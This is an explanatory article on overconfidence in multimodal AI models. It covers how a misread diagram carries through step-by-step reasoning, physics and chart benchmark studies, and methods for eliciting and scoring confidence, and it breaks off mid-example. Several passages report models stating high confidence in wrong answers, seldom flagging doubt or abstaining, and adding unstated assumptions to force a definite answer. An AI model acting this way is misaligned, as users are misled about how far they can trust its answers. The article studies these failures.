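# Overconfident step-by-step answers from multimodal models, and why they seldom flag their own limits

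## What does it mean for a multimodal model to be overconfident?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. People use these models to read charts, solve geometry problems from a figure, interpret medical scans and answer questions about photographs, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example when it reports 95% certainty on a set of answers but only two thirds are right. Images add another source of overconfidence, because a model can misread the image at the start and then reason correctly from the misreading, so that its answer looks as orderly as a correct one.

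Researchers have studied this mostly in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. The results apply to those systems, and the newest models may do better or worse.

### From picture to text

According to Vo's introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), almost every model of this kind encodes raw signals into vectors (lists of numbers), reasons over the vectors, and decodes the result into an output. In a common design, the model cuts the image into small squares, perhaps 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector. A network called a visual encoder then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a bit of line also carries information about the shape around it. The language model takes in these vectors, called visual tokens, together with the question. It writes its reply one token (a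 word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the question and the reply so far, then picks one and appends it.

Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba that turns up in many experiments on confidence, follows this plan. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a small network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token, and a language model. Some newer models do without the encoder. They feed the image patches almost directly into the language model, which then has to learn visual features from raw pixels, as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*

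Neither design requires the model to state how it read the image. Visual tokens are vectors, so a user cannot check them against the image. For example, a user might ask how much higher one bar in a chart is than another, when the first is at 40 and the second is at 25. If the model writes that the second bar is at 30, it generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of the reply, and the tokens that follow depend on it just as they would on a true sentence. The model then subtracts correctly and answers 10 instead of 15.

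### Chains of thought, prompted and trained

The steps that a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), in which PaLM 540B, a Google language model, set a new record on a collection of mathematical word problems when given a prompt containing eight worked examples with written-out steps. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer, without any examples, was enough to raise scores considerably. Both methods change only the prompt.

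A model trained to reason writes out its steps without being asked, because its developers rewarded it for answers it reached that way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest version of this training, used for a text-only model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. They rewarded correct final answers and required the model to place its reasoning between set tags, but they did not grade the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of reasoning grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. Qwen3-VL's developers trained its "thinking" variants in a related way, first fine-tuning them on long chains of thought and then applying reinforcement learning, partly on visual and textual tasks whose answers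 a program can check.

A reward for correct final answers scores all wrong answers the same, even if one includes a warning that a label was hard to read. Such training may still teach a model to recheck its work, but it gives no direct incentive to report doubt.

### Three things called confidence

"The model was confident" can mean that it worded its answer assuredly, that it reported a high number for its confidence, or that it assigned a high probability to the words of its answer. The same answer can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

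A reader first notices assured wording, such as "the difference is 10" instead of "the difference is probably 10". Linguists call words such as "probably" and "perhaps" epistemic markers. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether each of 13 language models uses a given marker to express a consistent level of confidence. The study estimated the confidence behind each marker by sampling more answers from the model and counting how many contradicted the original sentence. That confidence was fairly stable within one task but varied across tasks. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting confidence from the marker rose from 0.11 within a task to 0.26 across tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. So even someone who has studied how a particular model uses "probably" on one kind of question can't reliably tell how confident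 it is when it uses the word on another.

Stated confidence is the certainty a model reports when asked, usually as a number ("95%" or "9 out of 10"). The model generates that number as text, and nothing guarantees that it reflects the steps before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which Qwen3-VL-4B expressed doubt and corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer, and still reported 9 out of 10.

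Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Users normally don't see it. It measures how predictable those words are given all the preceding text, which is narrower than people tend to assume. Once a chain of thought has reached "40 minus 30", the token "10" is nearly certain to follow, even if the model misread the chart those numbers came from. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared token probability with stated confidence on multiple-choice questions about images, using five open-weight models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found that the two often diverged. A model could state high confidence in an option to which it had assigned a low probability.

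Researchers also ask a model the same question several times and count how often it gives its most common answer. This agreement is an outside measurement of the model's behaviour and does not appear in any single reply.

### Hedging, reporting low confidence, abstaining

When an image does not provide enough information to answer a question, a model can tell the user in several ways. It can hedge, giving the same answer in weaker wording. It can attach a low confidence score to the answer, so that a user or program can discard answers below a chosen threshold. Or it can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the image does not settle the question.

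*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstaining as refusing to answer but places expressions of uncertainty on the same spectrum. It counts replies that decline and then guess anyway as partial abstention. The narrower sense, refusal alone, is more useful for measurement, because a model can be good at refusing and bad at expressing uncertainty, or the reverse.

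Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested whether Qwen3-4B, a small text-only model, expresses uncertainty when the evidence leaves a question open. They switched off its reasoning mode and gave it short puzzles such as this one. A pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. Is it in the blue box? A sound reply has to show uncertainty. Over 300 open puzzles, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in a sentence, in 27% when it had the option of replying "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The scoring of the ratings was lenient, since anything below 5 counted as uncertain. When the evidence settled the answer, the model consistently expressed certainty, as it should.

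These percentages come from one small model tested without pictures, and the instructions differed between versions, so they should not be applied to larger models. The spread between them is still a reason to read other studies carefully. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three leading multimodal models rarely abstained under standard prompting, on a test of 2,079 samples that included deliberately unanswerable questions. This result doesn't show how often the same models would have hedged, or what confidence score they would have given.

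### Error, hallucination and unfaithful reasoning

Overconfidence is easy to confuse with other failures that often accompany it. Plain error is the easiest to distinguish. A strong model that is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence is overconfident, while a weak model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence is not.

Hallucination concerns what the model asserts. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) defines it, for multimodal models, as generated content that the visual input does not support, and treats the decision whether to attempt an answer as a separate matter. The bar at 30 fits this definition. If the model had written that the bar seemed to be at about 30 but that the axis was hard to read, the content would have been just as unsupported, but the model's confidence would have been much more reasonable. A model can also be overconfident without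 any visual hallucination, as when it reads both bars correctly, subtracts incorrectly and reports 99% confidence.

Finally, a model's confidence is a separate matter from whether its chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues showing that written chains are not always faithful. When Wei and colleagues had a model write its steps after the answer instead of before, the gain in accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the model was making some use of the steps. Wei and colleagues still described the computation behind an answer as an open question. In the bar-chart case, the chain may be a faithful record of how the model took the bar to be at 30 and used that number, even though the model was too sure of the result. Another model might write a chain that has little to do with its answer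 and still report confidence that matches its accuracy.

### A worked example with two factors

Suppose a model answers many questions about diagrams. Its diagram reading, meaning what it takes the picture to show, is right with probability 0.70. Given a right reading, its reasoning is right with probability 0.95. The probability that it gets to the answer by reading correctly and then reasoning correctly is

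0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.

Out of 1,000 questions, then, the model misreads the diagram in 300, reads it correctly but reasons badly in 35, and gets both steps right in 665. If it reports 95% confidence throughout, that figure accurately reflects how reliably it reasons from a correct reading but ignores how often it misreads the diagram. Better reasoning hardly helps here, because raising its reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the share of questions with both steps right only from 0.665 to 0.693, and even perfect reasoning would increase it only to 0.70.

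Some of the other 335 answers will be right by luck. For example, a model that reads both bars 5 units too high, at 45 and 30, still gets the correct difference of 15. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 correct answers to text-only word problems and found that 2 had been reached by coincidence through faulty chains. With four answer options and pure guessing, about a quarter of the 335 would be right, bringing accuracy to roughly 75%. To justify the reported 95%, about 85% of them would have to be right by luck, which seems very unlikely on any test that requires the image.

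Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from the same division. An incorrect answer may come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning after a correct reading, and a single confidence score mixes the two, so they train models to report visual confidence and reasoning confidence separately. They combine the scores with the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower value. For 0.70 and 0.95 the harmonic mean is about 0.81, below the ordinary average of 0.825 but well above the product of 0.665. It should not be read as the probability that both stages succeeded. They also train the combined score against whether the answer was right, so the model can learn to compensate by reporting lower visual and reasoning scores.

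### What would count as evidence

A confident error, or even a collection of them, does not show that a model is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model will still get about 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong when it is 95% confident in each. Welch and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a model grows steadily surer that a length is 3 inches when it is actually 2. The example illustrates their proposed mechanism well, but the evidence for that mechanism comes from experiments on four datasets and three model families.

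Evidence of overconfidence requires a reasonably large group of answers, a confidence recorded for each, and an independent check of which were right. If a model reports 95% confidence on each of 20 questions and misses 3, a perfectly calibrated model would miss at least that many about one time in thirteen. If it misses 67 out of 200, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The choice of questions also matters, because a set assembled from a model's known failures will make that model look overconfident however well calibrated it usually is.

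Experimenters can also test for overconfidence with questions that the evidence cannot settle, because they know in advance that a confident answer is unwarranted. If they crop the second bar out of the chart and ask for the difference again, a model that answers "15" without qualification has claimed more than the picture supports, even though 15 happens to be correct. Here too, establishing that a model tends to be overconfident requires measuring how often it does this across many such questions.

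A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. The model in the worked example could report 66.5% on every question. Its confidence would then match its accuracy, leaving luck aside, but would not help distinguish the misread diagrams from the others. The model would lack what researchers call discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that a model could get good calibration scores by learning how often it tends to be right at each level of difficulty, without ever checking whether it had read the particular image correctly.

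## What happens to the reasoning when the model misreads the diagram?

Telling a misread picture from faulty reasoning requires grading the model's description of the picture separately from its later steps. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, did this by hand for 1,890 answers to a physics test.

### A physics test graded in three parts

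The Classical Relativity Concept Inventory has 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks to moving observers. Many include hand-drawn scenes. Three of the researchers had helped develop the test, and neither the questions nor the answers were online when the team ran the models, between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. The models therefore could not have memorised the answers, although the physics is standard textbook material.

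The team submitted each question as a screenshot, 30 times each, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with no memory carried over between runs. The prompt told the model to describe the picture, work through the physics, then answer with a letter. Coders judged, yes or no, whether the description was right, whether the model applied the physics correctly even if it had misread the picture, and whether the chosen letter followed from what the model had written. They judged only the text, so a "visual error" here means a wrong written description and doesn't imply anything about what happened inside the model.

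Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 first-year physics students had averaged 62%. This is not a fair ranking of the models, because the Gemini models ran with their default reasoning and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off. GPT-5.2's reasoning was off because OpenAI's interface does not let users set the temperature (the randomness of sampling) while it is on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 reached 85% to 86%.

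Most of the wrong answers began with a misreading of the diagram, including all 19 from Gemini 3 Flash. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 72 wrong answers, 64 combined a wrong description with correct physics. GPT-5.2's record was more mixed, and on two questions, Q17 and Q21, it described the scene correctly but got the physics wrong.

To check the grading, two authors independently marked the same 180 responses and disagreed on only 2 of 540 marks, both about the physics. A single coder then graded the rest, roughly nine tenths of the total. The 180 were deliberately difficult cases, but all of them came from GPT-5.2, and none came from Q4, the question the paper discusses at greatest length. On Q15 and Q16, the opening descriptions were mostly too general to grade, so the coders based the visual mark on what the model said about the picture later, in its physics. This makes the visual and reasoning marks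 for those two questions less independent than the scheme suggests.

### A drone crossing a river

In Q4, Roberto sits on a bridge and watches Alice pass on a boat that moves along the river at constant speed. Just then, a drone leaves point P and flies at constant speed to point Q on the opposite bank. Does Alice measure a drone speed greater than, equal to, or less than the one Roberto measures, or is it impossible to say without knowing the speeds of the boat and the drone?

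The drone flies at right angles to the river. The drawing is in perspective, though, so the line from P to Q looks diagonal on the page. Let u be the drone's speed for Roberto, w the boat's speed, and θ the angle between the drone's path and the boat's course. The speed s that Alice measures is given by

s² = u² + w² − 2uw cos θ.

When θ is a right angle, cos θ is zero, so s² = u² + w², and s is greater than u however fast the boat is going. About 84% of the students chose "greater".

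Suppose the path really does slant in the boat's direction, at 60° to its course, and the drone flies at 10 metres per second. Alice then measures the drone's speed as about 8.7 metres per second if the boat moves at 4, and about 13.2 if it moves at 15. The comparison now depends on the boat's speed, so "impossible to determine" is the correct answer to this different problem. GPT-5.2 chose it in all 30 runs. The coders marked all 30 responses as having a wrong description, correct physics and a letter consistent with both.

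Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in 28 runs. Gemini 3 Pro answered "greater" in 12 runs, "impossible to determine" in 12 and "less" in 6. The answer "less" requires a slow boat as well as a slanting path. In four of those six responses, the model added its own assumption that boats are generally slower than drones, which gave a definite answer to a problem that the misreading had left without one.

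Tufino and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's answers to Q4 as confidently wrong. They did not ask the models for their confidence or measure token probability, so they could only infer confidence from unhedged wording and repeated answers. The repetition shows that the answer was stable under random sampling, but not what confidence GPT-5.2 would have stated if asked, which could have been 95% or 60%. It also shows that checking for disagreement across samples can miss an error, since GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to this question every time.

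The chosen option, "Impossible to determine," is also easy to mistake for an admission of limits. It means only that the two speeds are missing and expresses no doubt about the drawing.

Misreading a single word can lead the model to a wrong answer, just as misreading a diagram can. The first English version of Q1 described a reference frame as "comoving" with a body, and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only one of 30 runs. When the team replaced the word with "attached", it answered correctly in 24. The model had often taken "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, and had based its reasoning on that interpretation.

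### Right answers from misread pictures

Q15 is about a container of liquid on a frictionless slope, and the models had to interpret pictures showing the liquid's surface at different angles. The coders marked Gemini 3 Flash as misdescribing the pictures in 23 of 30 runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 25. Both models still answered correctly every time, because the option they misread was one of the wrong ones. All three models also misread the layout in Q3 and still chose the right letter.

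A model that reported 99% confidence on Q15 would look almost perfectly calibrated on that question, even though most of its replies described the picture wrongly. Its good calibration would not protect anyone who relied on the description for another purpose.

Sometimes two errors cancel and the model gets the right answer. In one response to Q16, which adds friction to the slope, GPT-5.2 argued that the water surface would tilt even more steeply than the slope itself, which is physically impossible. It then misread the pictures and so picked the correct one. A student who asked for an explanation would have received a right answer with a nonsensical justification. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already raised this concern about the rationales that GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, gave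 for its answers about medical images.

A model can also answer correctly while making little use of the diagram. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli et al., 2024) tested mid-2024 models on diagrams of labelled items joined by arrows. When the items and arrows were random, GPT-4o recognised the text labels with 99% accuracy but identified which items were connected only 77% of the time, on questions with four options. Across nine models, accuracy on the connection questions averaged 59%, rising to 71% when the arrows joined items with related meanings. This suggests that the models were partly guessing the arrows from what they knew about the items.

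Hou and colleagues then asked GPT-4o which animal in a food web preys on another and how many food chains the diagram contains. They erased all the arrows and asked again, then drew random arrows and asked a third time. The answers stayed the same, even though the random arrows had changed the correct answers. This was one diagram and one model, and GPT-4o gained only 6 points from meaningful arrows in the larger experiment, so it was evidently reading many of them. Still, the test shows why a correct answer about a familiar subject is poor evidence that the model read the picture. On an ordinary food web, background knowledge and the picture agree, so nobody would notice which one the model used.

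### Is the reasoning after a misreading usually sound?

In Q4 the physics was all correct. Polygons are a simpler test of whether that is typical, because the reasoning only requires remembering how many sides a shape has and adding. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from early 2025 and before. The language model inside every one of them answered correctly when asked in words alone how many sides a heptagon has. Yet ten of the 13 models named a regular heptagon correctly less than 1% of the time when shown a picture of one.

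The researchers then showed the models two shapes at once and asked them to name the shapes, recall how many sides each has, and add the numbers. They scored each sum against both the shapes in the picture and the shapes the model had named. For example, if the picture showed a pentagon and a square and the model mistook the pentagon for a hexagon, the right answer was 9, but 10 was the correct sum for the shapes it named. GPT-4o named the shapes with 73% accuracy. It recalled the side counts for the shapes it had named almost without error and added those counts correctly 98% of the time, but its totals were right for the actual picture only 56% of the time.

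Six of the 13 models reliably added up the side counts they had read from the diagram. Janus-Pro's sums matched its own side counts only 63% of the time and LLaMA-3.2's only 38%, and two models specialised in mathematics failed the sequence altogether. Capable models therefore tend to reason soundly from a misread diagram, while weaker ones may get both the reading and the reasoning wrong.

The visual encoder seems to cause part of the problem. Rudman and colleagues compared the vectors that the encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model, produces for different images. Of the 20 images closest to a given triangle, 99% were also triangles. Of those closest to a heptagon, 41% were heptagons, and most of the others were hexagons or octagons. If a language model receives nearly the same vectors for shapes with six, seven and eight sides, it has little information to reason from, even if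 it can count well. Tufino and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the errors in their physics test but did not test it.

In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures a correct reading of the diagram would fix. They gave physics and geometry problems to five models released in 2025, first with the original diagram and then with a description written by a person in its place. With the description, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram. The four open-weight models solved only between 7% and 19% of theirs, so most of their failures had some other cause, presumably the physics. In geometry, each of the five models solved between a third and just under three fifths of the problems it had failed with the diagram.

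Even these figures may overstate the role of vision. Jaiswal and colleagues count as perception the ability to recognise the principles a diagram depicts, so a human description of it could supply some of the physics as well as the layout.

They also found that a diagram can do harm. When Qwen2.5-VL 72B was given the diagrams for problems it had solved from the text alone in one physics collection, it failed 46% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's highest such failure rate in any collection was 26%. These rates include some failures that would have happened without the diagram, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it on a second attempt. On average, the diagrams still helped. In the geometry collection where they mattered most, accuracy across the five models rose from 13% without the diagram to 47% with it.

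### What more reasoning repairs

More reasoning might help a model detect that it misread a diagram. Tufino and colleagues tested this by rerunning GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort. The results for individual questions, reported in the preprint of *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), vary a great deal.

| Question | Main error with reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, medium | Correct, high | Students |
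|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q17, pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Q21, orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| Q15, liquid on a smooth slope | Misreading | 7% | 60% | 90% | 21% |
| Q20 | Misreading | 10% | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Q16, liquid on a rough slope | Misreading | 3% | 23% | 13% | 39% |
| Q4, drone and boat | Misreading | 0% | 7% | 13% | 84% |

Reasoning removed nearly all the physics errors but barely helped on Q4, where GPT-5.2 was still wrong in 26 of 30 runs at high effort. Misreadings also dominated on Q15 and Q20, yet reasoning produced large gains on both. These results support a narrower claim than Tufino and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning cannot compensate for a misread picture. They also list Q15 among the questions where deeper reasoning removed faulty physics, which is hard to reconcile with their own coding of its errors as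 mostly misreadings.

The coders graded only the runs with reasoning off, so the study doesn't show how GPT-5.2 got Q15 right with reasoning on. It may have described the containers correctly, or it may have still misdescribed them and chosen the right letter anyway, as the Gemini models did.

The paper also presents the declines from medium to high effort, on Q20 and Q16, as a sign that too much reasoning does harm. The declines amount to four and three runs out of 30, respectively, which chance could easily produce.

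A newer version of a model can fix one misreading but not another. When Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, the team repeated the test with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, under somewhat different settings. The score rose from 13% to 100% on Q20 but fell from 40% to 17% on Q4.

### When longer reasoning moves away from the picture

The physics test varied the effort setting, so it did not show what happens within a single chain of thought as it grows. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, using three small open-weight reasoning models. They cut the chain off at commas, full stops and line breaks, made the model answer immediately, and plotted accuracy against the amount of reasoning done. Accuracy rose, levelled off, then began to fall. On two tests that depend heavily on the image, it ended more than 2 percentage points below its peak, which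 nearly cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1, and it classed 55% as perception errors, such as misread charts, and 33% as logic errors. Vision-R1 would have answered correctly in a substantial share of the perception-error cases if stopped earlier. That measure is generous, as the researchers acknowledge, because it counts a case as recoverable if any of many stopping points yields the right answer, and on a multiple-choice question some will do so by luck.

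Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". In one example, the share of the model's attention going to the image fell almost to zero as the chain of reasoning grew. (Attention is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when computing the next one.) Some fall is expected, because each new sentence adds text that competes with the image. Better evidence is that final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points when the researchers reinserted the image at intervals during the reasoning. So visual forgetting is probably real in these models, though its measured effect on accuracy is modest.

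This fault differs from the one in Q4, where the description was wrong before the physics reasoning began. In its error analysis, *ThinkWise* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to reason, reserves "perception error" for reasoning built on a misread premise and uses "ineffective deep reasoning" for chains that drift away from the visual evidence and rely on language habits or false premises. Stopping early or showing the image again may help with drift, but there is less reason to expect either to help when the model misread the image at the start.

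### Newer models

These tests mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. By mid-2026 leading models scored 80% to 90% on older chart-reading tests, so Garre, Mutty and colleagues at Surge AI collected 100 harder charts, of the kinds that engineers, doctors and traders use, for *Chartography* (2026). In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, answered 45% correctly. They kept a chart only if at least one leading model had failed on it, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the score, which is a poor measure of how often such models misread charts in general.

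In one frequent pattern, which resembles Q4, the model picks the right curve, formula and procedure but misreads one value and carries it through to a wrong result. In a growth-chart example, the task was to find the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile, to the nearest half centimetre. The expert answer was 101.0 cm, with anything from 100 to 101 accepted. One model followed the correct curve but reported 101.5. Garre and colleagues point out that such errors are hard to spot on inspection because nearly every step is right.

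In the models' written reasoning, longer chains often kept the misread value and worked out more of its consequences without rechecking the chart. Yet more effort raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 4.5 points, and raised GPT-5.4's score from 14% to 30%. These findings are compatible, since extra reasoning can help on many charts and still leave a particular misreading uncorrected. The scores don't reflect whether any model warned that a value was hard to read, because the grader took the last answer each model committed to and ignored any hedging.

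*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 54%. The paper attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image does not show directly, and 5% to reasoning. It excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, which must have lowered the reasoning share, and questions that a closer look at the image would settle, which would have lowered the perception share. The percentages therefore describe this set of questions and shouldn't be applied to geometry or charts.

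Different models also tended to fail in the same way. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which come from competing companies, had likewise both misread the drone's path as slanting. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check on a misread diagram than it may seem.

More effort generally raised scores in this test too, but unevenly. On questions about what had happened before the picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra scored 48% at medium effort, 64% at high, 50% at the next level and 56% at the maximum.

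Letting models re-examine the image did more. Guo and colleagues tested four combinations of model and agent software on 388 of the questions. The software lets the model take many steps and use tools to look again. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51%. Across the four combinations, failures from missing a visual cue fell from 154 to 110, and those from misidentifying something fell from 181 to 147. Occasionally a model abandoned a correct first reading. Depth errors, in which a model assumed that things overlapping in the flat image were lined up in space, barely changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging part of a picture shows finer detail but does not restore the third dimension, and the line that GPT-5.2 misread in Q4 was drawn in perspective.

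## How is a model's confidence elicited and scored?

To test a model for overconfidence, researchers need a number for its confidence in each answer. They can ask the model for one, compute one from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, sample more answers and measure how often they agree, or rate how confident the wording sounds. The scores that summarise these numbers measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

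### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models image problems, such as finding the maximum flow through a drawn network. They told the models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence score, each between set tags so that a program could extract them. For a bar chart, a similar prompt might read: "How much higher is the first bar than the second? Reason step by step, then give your answer and your confidence that it is correct, from 0% to 100%." The network prompt also included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%, which could bias the models' scores towards that figure. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used the same 0% to 100% scale for 2,500 very hard academic questions, about 14% of which include an image.

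Results can also depend on when a model is asked about its confidence. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, asked models to say whether they were certain of an answer, either in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asking in a second turn produced more wrong answers marked as certain on two of three question sets, and about as many on the third. Ding and colleagues suggest that having its own answer in the conversation misleads the model into affirming it.

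Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and works with any model that can reply, including commercial ones. Stated confidence is also the only one of these numbers that an ordinary user can easily get.

### Using the model's probabilities

Instead of reading a percentage from the reply, researchers can ask the model whether its answer is correct and look at the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Welch and colleagues compute

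confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has probability 0.72, "no" has 0.08, and other words share the remaining 0.20, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" excludes the probability assigned to irrelevant words.

Small differences in wording can change what this number means. Welch and colleagues describe the method as asking the model whether the answer is correct, but the prompt in their appendix asks whether it is confident in the answer. In their chain-of-thought condition, the model also writes out reasons before its "yes" or "no", and those reasons may make one of the two words nearly inevitable.

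A model's confidences in competing answers may not sum to 1, whether they come from this method or from stated percentages. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a text-only Qwen model and elicited its confidence in each answer. Each question has only one right answer, so the confidences in the different answers should sum to 1. The sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average with stated percentages, and by about 4 with a true-or-false version of the formula above, because the model gave high confidence to several incompatible answers when asked about each separately.

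Token probability requires no extra question. Researchers take the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it, and multiply:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L,

where L is the number of tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so an answer of five tokens at 0.9 each gets only 0.59. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the tokens, reversing the sign and taking the exponential. It comes to 1.11 for an answer of any length whose tokens all have probability 0.9, and lower values mean more confidence. Since perplexity is not on a scale from 0 to 1, nobody can compare it directly with accuracy, but it can still rank answers from most to least doubtful.

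Another weakness of token probability is that it depends on how the answer is worded. If a model splits its probability between "15" and "fifteen", each form looks uncertain even though the total probability for the number is high.

### Sampling more answers

For agreement across samples, Welch and colleagues ask the same question K times, usually with K = 10, and compute

agreement = (replies that give the most common answer) / K.

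If seven of ten replies to the bar-chart question give 15 and three give 10, agreement is 0.7. Ding and colleagues instead generate a reference answer with random sampling turned off, then count how many of ten random samples match it. If the reference answer is 10, its confidence is 0.3.

This method needs only the replies, but generating each one takes a lot of computation when the chain of thought is long. Researchers also have to decide which replies count as the same answer, which is easy with multiple choice. For free text, Ding and colleagues used a separate, small language model as judge, while Matta and colleagues had the model under test judge its own answers. Matta and colleagues dropped refusals before counting, so a model that declined 10 times out of 16 and gave the same answer the other 6 times would score 100%. That score leaves out the refusals, which are the most relevant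 replies for judging whether a model admits its limits.

Agreement among a model's replies reflects its uncertainty only if the replies vary when it is uncertain. With the randomness turned off, agreement would normally be 100% on every question. Even with the randomness on, agreement can be high when a model repeats the same misreading, as GPT-5.2 did on the drone question. Ding and colleagues tried to expose such errors by rephrasing the question, adding faint noise to the image, or mixing in answers from two other models. None of these is sure to help when a drawing misleads every model in the same way.

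### Rating the wording

A model that never states its confidence as a number may still express it through words like "clearly" or "perhaps". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured how decisive the wording of text-only models was. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each step of a chain of thought from 0 (not at all assertive) to 1 (extremely assertive). Their prompt includes scored examples to anchor the ratings. A sentence stating that someone was "probably" born in a certain town gets 0.689, one that puts the odds at about even gets 0.506, and "The answer is 100" gets 1.0.

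On 300 short factual answers containing hedges, the ratings had a correlation of 0.884 with human survey ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. On 759 longer texts, the correlation with human ratings was 0.629. Steps in a chain of thought are often more like the longer texts, so the ratings are probably less reliable for those steps than for short answers.

The prompt also instructs the judge to give the maximum score when a reply avoids the question, and in one of its examples, "not enough information" scores 1.0. This makes sense for a measure of hedging, since the phrase contains no hedge. But a model that always abstained would get the maximum score for decisiveness, so researchers have to count abstentions separately.

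Gani and colleagues then compare the decisiveness of each step, D, with a separate estimate of the model's confidence in it, C:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|.

If a step contains a "probably", valued at 0.69, and the model reproduces that step in only four of ten samples, the score is 1 − |0.69 − 0.40| = 0.71. The formula does not include accuracy, so if a model misreads a drawing the same way every time and describes it without hedging, its wording still matches its confidence perfectly. The score also depends on how researchers estimate C. Gani and colleagues estimated it separately from the model's internal vectors, its token probabilities and repeated samples, and these methods often gave conflicting results for the same chain of thought.

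| Method | Access needed | Typical cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Replies only | One reply, sometimes a short second turn |
| Probability of "yes" | Token probabilities | One reply and a second turn |
| Token probability of the answer | Token probabilities | One reply |
| Agreement across samples | Replies only | About ten replies |
| Decisiveness of wording | Replies only | One reply and a judge model |

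Anyone can compute token probabilities for an open-weight model. For a commercial model, it depends on whether the company's interface returns them.

### Calibration scores for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions about diagrams. It reports 95% confidence in eight answers and gets five of them right. It reports 60% confidence in the other two and gets one right.

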